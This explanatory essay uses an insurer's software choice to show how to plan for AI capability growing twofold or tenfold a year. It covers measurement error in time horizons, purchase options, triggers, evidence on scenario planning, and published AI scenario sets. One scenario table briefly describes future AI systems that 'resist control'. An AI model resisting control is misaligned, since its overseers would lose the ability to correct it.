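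The Agency regularly reviews the plan and tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and development along the river. If the sea rises faster than expected, the Agency can bring the later steps forward without designing a new plan. In its 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

The insurer can build a similar plan, tying each step to the 80% time horizon on its own claims, which is 30 minutes at the end of 2026.

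| Step | Horizon needed | Date, 2x world | Date, 10x world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a test suite and sign short contracts | None | Now | Now |
| Let agents settle routine claims | 4 hours | End of 2029 | November 2027 |
| Reorganise the department around agents | 40 hours | Spring 2033 | November 2028 |

The insurer has a much harder task than the Environment Agency because it has far less time to notice which future is arriving and respond. The Thames plan covers two futures that differ threefold by the end of the century, whereas the 2x and 10x worlds differ by that much after about eight months.

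### How long it takes to tell the worlds apart

Measurement error limits how quickly any signpost can work. In January 2026, METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimate. Suppose the insurer knows its starting horizon exactly, but a single later reading could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table shows the possible readings in minutes.

| Months on | True horizon, 2x world | Possible readings, 2x world | True horizon, 10x world | Possible readings, 10x world |
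|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 18 to 98 | 95 | 41 to 218 |
| 12 | 60 | 26 to 138 | 300 | 130 to 690 |
| 18 | 85 | 37 to 195 | 949 | 412 to 2,182 |

After six months, a reading of 70 minutes could come from either world. The ranges stop overlapping only when the lowest possible reading in the 10x world is higher than the highest possible reading in the 2x world. After t years, that means:

10^t ÷ 2.3 > 2^t × 2.3, or 5^t > 2.3² = 5.29

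This happens when t is 1.03, or after a little more than a year.

How long a planner must wait depends heavily on how accurate the measurement is. METR's lower limit for Opus 4.5 implies that the estimate could be too high by a factor of only 1.9. If it could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the two worlds can be told apart after about 11 months. On METR's older set of tasks, the upper limit for the same model was 4.4 times the estimate. With an error that large in either direction, the wait would be 22 months. METR roughly halved the wait by adding more tasks, especially long ones. If the starting level is also uncertain by a factor of 2.3, and the two errors are unrelated, the wait rises to about two years.

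A planner can act before the ranges separate completely. Suppose the insurer picks the world whose true horizon is closer to its reading on a logarithmic scale, and suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve on that scale. If the factor of 2.3 covers 95% of errors, the insurer would pick the wrong world about 17% of the time after six months and 3% after a year.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much a mistake costs. At even odds, waiting a year gains the insurer $2.5 million over choosing B today, provided that it then picks the right system. Picking the wrong one after waiting leaves it $26 million worse off on average than picking the right one. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below about 10%. A reading after a year is reliable enough, but one as unreliable as the six-month reading would not be.

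### Buying time before the evidence arrives

The problem is worse for a purchase with an 18-month lead time. If a company waits a little over a year for the ranges to separate before ordering, the equipment arrives about two and a half years after the start. By then, measured capability will have grown almost sixfold if it doubles each year and about 340-fold if it grows tenfold each year.

A lower trigger does not solve this. Suppose the last step in the insurer's plan requires new equipment by the time the horizon reaches 40 hours, and the equipment must be ordered 18 months ahead. In the 2x world the insurer should order when the horizon is about 14 hours. In the 10x world it should order at 76 minutes, because the horizon will grow 32-fold in those 18 months. If it always orders at 76 minutes, the equipment will arrive on time in the 10x world and about three and a half years too early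 in the 2x world. For the routine claims in the second step, no trigger is safe, because in the 10x world the horizon reaches four hours in 11 months and it would already be too late to order.

What the company can do is buy an option beforehand. It pays a supplier a fee today to start the 18-month clock, and decides after a year whether to complete the purchase. In the 10x world it then gets the equipment at month 18 instead of month 30. The option is worth buying when:

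p × value of having the equipment a year earlier > fee

If p, the probability of the 10x world, is 0.3, and an extra year of use would be worth $40 million in that world and nothing in the 2x world, the company should pay a fee of up to $12 million (0.3 × $40 million). The fee works like the deposit in Pindyck's example, where starting early made sense only if the firm could abandon the factory cheaply.

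Companies can also divide a large project into stages, beginning with whatever takes longest and costs least. The owner of a future data centre can apply for permits and a grid connection years before deciding how many chips to buy. Buying the chips last also gets more computing power for the same money, because chips improve in value every year. The Environment Agency has similarly set aside land along the Thames, which costs much less than a barrier. Without that land, the Agency might have nowhere to build one.

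### RAND's indicators

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments track five signposts for AI: how well models reason about unfamiliar problems, how much of AI research is automated, how much economic value AI produces, how much companies spend on training, and how well models perform on tasks that matter to national security. They consider the automation of AI research the most important early sign of rapid gains. Tracking it could give planners evidence sooner, because automation could cause faster growth and may show up before that growth does. But AI companies can best measure it, and competition gives them a reason to keep the results private.

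Sarma and colleagues also give two examples of events that should make planners reconsider a slow timeline: an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. If "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 has to triple. At 50% success, that would happen around May 2027 in the 10x world and the middle of 2028 in the 2x world. The first event will therefore probably occur within two years in either world, and only its date would help planners tell the two worlds apart. A planner should write down the expected dates now, since it will be easy to claim afterwards that the event came on schedule.

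Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. They would tie extra help for workers to job losses, which would come far too late to trigger security measures. Test scores would be a poor trigger for unemployment benefits, because a government could end up paying for job losses that never come.

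### Should a trigger be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues advise against letting these indicators trigger a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. In their view, the right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about its significance when a system crosses it, and the right response depends on unforeseen circumstances. They see the indicators as a way to organise regular assessments and give people a common vocabulary.

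The same history can support the opposite conclusion, because governments may have done nothing when AI passed those exams because nobody had promised to act. Mengesha and colleagues describe the "if-then commitments" that some AI developers have adopted, in which a dangerous ability triggers specific safety measures. Developers can then decide in advance who will act and how, without having to predict when. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare similarly, so that well before a model crosses the threshold, officials know who has the authority, money and expertise to respond.

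They also acknowledge that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. AI developers have published substantially different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has reached one. Without checks and enforcement, commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint. The parties can reduce later disputes by agreeing in advance on the test, the organisation that will run it and the score that counts.

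Measurement error is the best reason to be careful with automatic triggers. If the insurer measures a four-hour horizon and the reading may be wrong by a factor of 2.3, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. Acting on that reading immediately is acceptable if the response is to run more tests or let agents handle a few more routine claims under supervision, because the insurer can reverse either within a week. If the response is to dismiss experienced staff, acting on a single false reading could do lasting damage.

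The insurer can therefore make the cheap, reversible responses automatic and use the same signpost to require a decision on the costly ones. Its rules might require the board to meet within 30 days of a four-hour reading, review a second measurement, and record its reasons if it decides to do nothing. The directors can still respond to unforeseen circumstances, but they have to make a decision. When a danger is too urgent to wait for a board meeting, such as an agent that starts paying fraudulent claims, the automatic response should be to switch the agent off, and the board should meet afterwards.

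## Does scenario planning improve decisions, and are two worlds enough?

Working through scenarios changes what people recommend, but nobody has shown that their decisions then turn out better. Testing a plan against two worlds can reveal that it depends on one growth rate, but two are too few to show that the plan is safe.

### Experiments with students

Government agencies in the United States and France began planning with scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell followed in the late 1960s. Shell's response to the 1973 oil crisis made the method famous, and by 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used it. Experiments came much later. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with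 students.

Two of the three tested whether scenarios make people less sure of themselves. That would usually be an improvement, because ranges that people are 90% sure contain the true value do so only about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008). They found that information technology professionals were about as overconfident as students.

In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast figures such as profit margin or market share for a strategic problem they had chosen, with a confidence range around each. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. But the experiment had no control group, so they might have done the same after thinking about the problem for longer. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker also found that asking people for reasons an extreme outcome might happen could narrow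 their ranges, because they didn't believe the reasons. A board that finds the 10x world absurd might likewise end the exercise more confident in the 2x world than before.

In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite of Schoemaker's main result. Psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. In the third experiment, in 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios made students less easily swayed by how a problem was worded. The students also rated their own decisions as better, but self-ratings are weak evidence of decision quality.

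### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested experts in workshops they ran for three American transport planning agencies, which wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The experts included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each one filled in a questionnaire beforehand, spent the morning in a group that studied a single scenario, and then answered the same questions again. In the afternoon the groups compared their conclusions across three or four scenarios, and everyone answered a third time.

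The full-day workshops changed many of the experts' judgements. At a state transport department, experts changed either their recommendation or their confidence in it in 55% of 343 judgements, and at an ocean port in 69% of 285. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 81.1% before the workshop to 81.4% after it.

Experts at the port changed their judgements of investments in different directions depending on the scenario they had studied. When they changed their judgement of an investment after the morning session, they became more favourable to it 47% of the time, or 63% if their group had found it useful in its scenario. Those who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for experts overall.

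A single scenario can therefore lead people to favour whatever option suits it. If the insurer's directors spent a day on the 10x world alone, they would probably become more supportive of the full rebuild. They should write down their own probabilities before they start, then work through both worlds before anyone votes.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose one of four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure.

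| Strategy | Share of choices before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4: set money aside for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This result is the most encouraging for the two-world test, which also tends to favour flexible options such as the insurer's modular system. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the shift suggests. Phadnis and colleagues could not have a control group because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. They had also led a discussion about which investments were useful in most scenarios, and this may have taught the experts to value flexibility. Their statistical test treated the 351 choices as independent, although only 27 people made them. Even after the workshop, half the choices were for the least flexible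 strategy, perhaps because the experts thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that building had to start in any scenario.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Scenarios can also distort people's sense of how likely things are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts to forecast political and economic events. His basic method was to have each expert rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes. In his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that experts who worked through scenarios then assigned probabilities that added up to more than one. A detailed story makes an outcome easier to imagine and so more believable, and people seldom lower their estimates of the alternatives to compensate.

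An error of this kind could change the insurer's choice. Suppose a director reads a vivid account of each world and gives the 10x world a 70% chance and the 2x world a 50% chance. On the original figures, the full rebuild has the highest expected value if the 10x world has more than a 60% chance, so the director votes for it. But the two chances add up to 120%. When both are scaled down to total 100%, the 10x world has about a 58% chance, and the modular system is the better choice.

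A little training may help. Tetlock later helped run a tournament that gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either scenario development or probabilistic reasoning. The scenario course included the rule that the chances of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says there is generally limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls this training a rare exception.

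### Why planners should calculate both worlds

Imagination is especially unreliable with exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people who extend an exponential series by intuition greatly underestimate its later values.

A planner who starts from METR's 27-hour time horizon, works out the first year correctly, and then adds the same number of hours every year after that will make a far larger error in the 10x world than in the 2x world.

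| After three years | 2x world | 10x world | Gap between the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the first year's gain each year | 108 hours | 756 hours | 7x |
| Multiplying each year | 216 hours | 27,000 hours | 125x |

After three years, a straight-line forecast that adds the first year's gain each year is too low by a factor of 2 in the 2x world and about 36 in the 10x world. It also makes the two worlds look much more alike than they are, so a plan that suits one may seem to suit both. Multiplying by the growth factor each year instead avoids both errors.

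### What studies of firms can and cannot show

Evidence that companies which plan with scenarios do better would be more convincing. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that such companies grew faster, made higher profits and earned a higher return on capital. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that success could lead to scenario planning, since strong companies may have more time and money for it. Companies also seldom publish how they plan, and many things besides the planning method affect how a decision turns out. Shell's success in 1973 is a single case, and people remember it because it went well.

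A stronger study would assign scenario planning to some companies at random and follow them for years, which few companies would accept. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues count 23 ways of building scenarios and report that researchers have tested few of them. Part of the reason is an objection the management scholar Henry Mintzberg made in 1977, that a laboratory removes the complexity that shapes how real organisations behave.

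Derbyshire and colleagues reply that experiments are still valuable if researchers test the same idea in different settings instead of repeating one procedure exactly. Phadnis and colleagues did this on a small scale and found the same pattern across different agencies and confidence scales. But their workshops used three or four scenarios, so they don't show whether two would have had the same effect.

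### Growth outside the two rates

The two-world design's first weakness is that growth may fall outside its range, as it already has on some measures. The 80% time horizon on OpenAI's own research work grew at roughly 1.6x a year in 2026, and Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 80x in one quarter. A planner who is almost certain that growth will fall between 2x and 10x may be overconfident, since McKenzie and colleagues found that people's 90% ranges miss about half the time.

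Planners can address this by asking how far below 2x and above 10x a year a plan still works. With no growth at all, the insurer's agents would still have a 30-minute horizon at the end of 2029, and a modular system built for frequent replacement would have cost more than a simple one for no benefit. At 20x a year, the horizon would reach 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and the insurer might have to ask whether customers still wanted the same kind of insurance rather than which claims system to buy.

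### Growth between the two rates

A plan can also succeed at both 2x and 10x a year and fail at a rate in between. Suppose a supplier offers the insurer option E, a cheap system tuned to today's models, with the right to a powerful new agent as soon as time horizons on claims reach 50 hours. At 2x a year, nobody has much better agents by the end of 2029, so the cheap system is good enough. At 10x a year, the new agent arrives at the end of 2028. At about 4.5x a year, the halfway rate on a logarithmic scale, horizons reach only 45 hours by the end of 2029. That is too short to trigger the upgrade, so the insurer is still using its old system while its rivals have had good agents for a year or more. The results might be as follows, in millions of dollars.

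| Option | 2x world | 4.5x growth | 10x world |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: modular, short contracts | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| E: cheap system, promised agent | 8 | −5 | 21 |

In the two-world test, E ranks above C under every rule because it does better in both worlds. Adding a third column for growth between twofold and tenfold a year shows the danger of testing only two worlds. This middle range deserves attention because several measures, such as training compute, are growing at such rates now.

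Planners don't need the third column for every option. If better agents steadily raise or lower an option's value, its result in the middle column will lie between its results at the two ends. The middle column matters when a result depends on crossing a threshold, as with E, or on the insurer and its rivals crossing one at different times.

### Switching from one rate to the other

Growth can also change pace partway through. Internet traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling each year. One year at 10x and two at 2x multiply a quantity by 40 in any order. The insurer's horizon would therefore reach 20 hours at the end of 2029 whichever came first, but the order affects what the insurer does before then.

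An insurer could read its signpost correctly and still choose badly, whether the fast year comes first or last. If it comes first, the horizon is 5 hours after a year. An insurer that had waited for this reading would conclude that it was in the 10x world and start the full rebuild, but in 2029 agents would have a horizon of 20 hours instead of the 500 it expected. If the fast year comes last, the horizon is 1 hour after the first year and 2 hours after the second. The insurer would probably have bought the system tuned to today's models, and its rivals would overtake it in 2029.

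The organization therefore has to keep measuring after it commits, and to expect its directors to react too slowly. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised Tetlock's experts, those who drew on many ideas changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, and those who relied on one big idea by 19%. If two directors begin at a 50% chance of the 10x world and see evidence that should take them to 90%, one who reacts like the first group would move to 74%, and one who reacts like the second would move to 58%. With a break-even point of 60% between the modular system and the full rebuild, they would still vote differently on the same evidence.

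### Even odds, best cases and worst cases

Having exactly two scenarios can tempt a director to give each a 50% chance. On the worsened figures, in which the modular system yields only 3 and 8, that director would choose the full rebuild. If the director actually thinks the 10x world has a 15% chance, the rebuild has an expected loss of $2.3 million.

"2x" and "10x" are better names for the two worlds than "pessimistic" and "optimistic" because they give only the growth rate, which doesn't determine which world is better. The 10x world is better for an insurer that has rebuilt its department and worse for one that hasn't. Neither rate sets a limit on how badly things can go. In one of the British government's slow-progress scenarios, a fall in AI markets in 2028 reduces lending and business investment, and a planner who thought of slow growth as the safe case might never consider that.

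### Whether capability is the right axis

How much AI capability grows may matter less than what people do with it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030 and forecast the American economy under each. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in the five years to 2030.

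| Scenario | AI in 2030, in brief | Probability | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Can do half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Can do almost all such jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Without assuming any scenario, the economists forecast growth of 2.5%. They thought even AI that could outperform people at most tasks would add less than one percentage point to that by 2030. In the rapid scenario, the AI professionals forecast growth of 3.7% by 2030 and 5.3% by 2050, while the economists forecast 3.5% for 2050. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, economists expected companies to take a long time to adopt the technology, and power stations and data centres to take years to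 build. Still, by the summary's calculation, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050.

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the uncertainty came from capability. They fitted a probability curve to each economist's forecasts, combined the curves, and divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible results are, into two parts:

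total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

The second part was 5.1% of the total for GDP growth in 2030. For the other outcomes, it ranged from almost nothing for household income to 6.1% for the share of wealth held by the richest tenth. Most of the variance (79%) came from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario. Another 16% came from disagreement between economists about what a given level of AI would do to growth, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach. Cunningham (2025) had argued the reverse, that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable it will become.

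The 5% figure describes what economists believe, and it depends heavily on the small effect they expect. With two scenarios, the variance between them is:

p(1 − p) × gap²

Here p is the probability of rapid progress, and the gap is the difference in average growth between rapid progress and the rest. A probability of 0.14 and a gap of one percentage point give a variance of 0.12, about 5% of the total of 2.2. Raising p to 0.5 would increase the share only to about 8%. But if rapid progress raised growth to 10% a year, the gap would be more than seven points and capability would account for about three-quarters of the variance. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

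The method also slightly understates the role of capability. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the future as a whole. If the median forecasts of 2.0% and 2.6% are representative, separating the two scenarios would raise capability's share from about 5% to between 8% and 9%. Respondents may also have pictured different AI systems when they read the same description.

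AI progress has since overtaken part of the slow scenario. By November 2026, the best public models could complete half of METR's 27-hour software tasks, although those tasks are tidier than most freelance work. In February 2026, while the survey was still running, a separate panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities but made similar economic forecasts. This supports the main finding that experts can become more confident in rapid AI progress without expecting a very different economy.

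A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue should therefore not rely on two capability growth rates alone. It would learn more by varying how quickly companies adopt AI and how many workers AI replaces. Capability growth matters more to a company that sells software tests, because its product could become worthless as soon as models can write the tests.

### Adding a second uncertainty

The insurer is between the two. Its results depend on what agents can do, but the original test also assumed that regulators would let agents settle claims. The next table, in millions of dollars, adds the possibility that the law requires an employee to approve every payment.

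| Option | 2x, agents may settle | 10x, agents may settle | 2x, staff must approve | 10x, staff must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tuned to today's models | 10 | −4 | 10 | 8 |
| B: full rebuild | −8 | 30 | −10 | −10 |
| C: modular, short contracts | 7 | 20 | 6 | 9 |

The full rebuild now makes money in only one of the four worlds. If all four are equally likely, its expected value is $0.5 million, compared with $11 million when the insurer considered only the growth rate. The modular system makes a profit in all four worlds and has the highest expected value, at $10.5 million. If staff must approve payments, the growth rate hardly matters, and the insurer would do better to spend its time finding out what the regulator plans.

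Planners can test whether they need a second uncertainty by holding the growth rate fixed and changing one other assumption at a time. If changing an assumption affects the results as much as switching between twofold and tenfold growth does, they should give that assumption its own columns.

### The British and European scenarios

Governments and research groups have built larger sets of scenarios in this way. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials test policies, builds five scenarios from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses, and international cooperation. The first version, from 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative.

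| Progress in capability by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Slows | Open Frontier | Wider adoption, cheap open models, widespread misuse |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | AI displaces many office workers, profits go abroad |
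| Accelerates | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts, and some systems resist control |

The pairs are a good argument against relying on capability alone. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. A British cybersecurity agency that planned only for "slow AI" would not know which of the two to prepare for. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although laws, costs or public distrust could prevent it.

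The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with even more possibilities. Its researchers chose nine of 25 factors to treat as yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or unimportant for policy, and grouped the rest. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting five futures: the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it.

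Several of these futures have alternative endings. In the Plateau, progress slows and investment dries up. In one ending, A Bright Winter, cheap, modest AI tools spread through daily life. In the other, Decentralised Mayhem, one last large training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. The endings diverge because of a single experiment in 2027, which nobody could predict from a yearly growth rate.

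Neither organisation gives probabilities, so users can't assume that each of five scenarios has a 20% chance. The Centre for Future Generations also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did so because misuse matters more for policy, not because those futures are unlikely. An insurer choosing software would have to add some of them back. It would also find less about the speed of adoption, which the researchers treated as a consequence of other factors and left out of their nine questions.

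### What two worlds are good for

Analysing two worlds takes much less work than analysing more. With three options, the insurer has to estimate six results for two worlds, 12 for four and 1,536 for all 512 combinations. Few organisations would estimate 1,536 results without a computer model, and many would not finish even 12 before the supplier's deadline. A director can also remember two growth rates in a meeting about something else and ask what a proposal would yield at each.

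Growth rates are also easy to update. Özcan and colleagues wrote the Plateau as a year-by-year story in which, by late 2026, AI companies have run short of data and money and progress has stalled. But METR found in November 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. A planner using the Plateau now has to rewrite its opening, while one using the 2x world only has to double the latest measurement. AI could still slow down in 2027, and the 2x world would represent that as well as it did a year ago.

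The best argument for using two worlds is that one bad result is enough to show that a decision works in only one of them. The insurer found that the system tuned to today's models loses money in the 10x world and that the full rebuild loses money in the 2x world. A third scenario could not change either result, though a planner who considers one of the worlds very unlikely may still choose to take the risk. Passing in both worlds proves much less, as option E shows. The insurer can therefore limit further checks to the few options that pass, testing them against no growth, growth of 4.5x a year, a change of pace and a stricter regulator.
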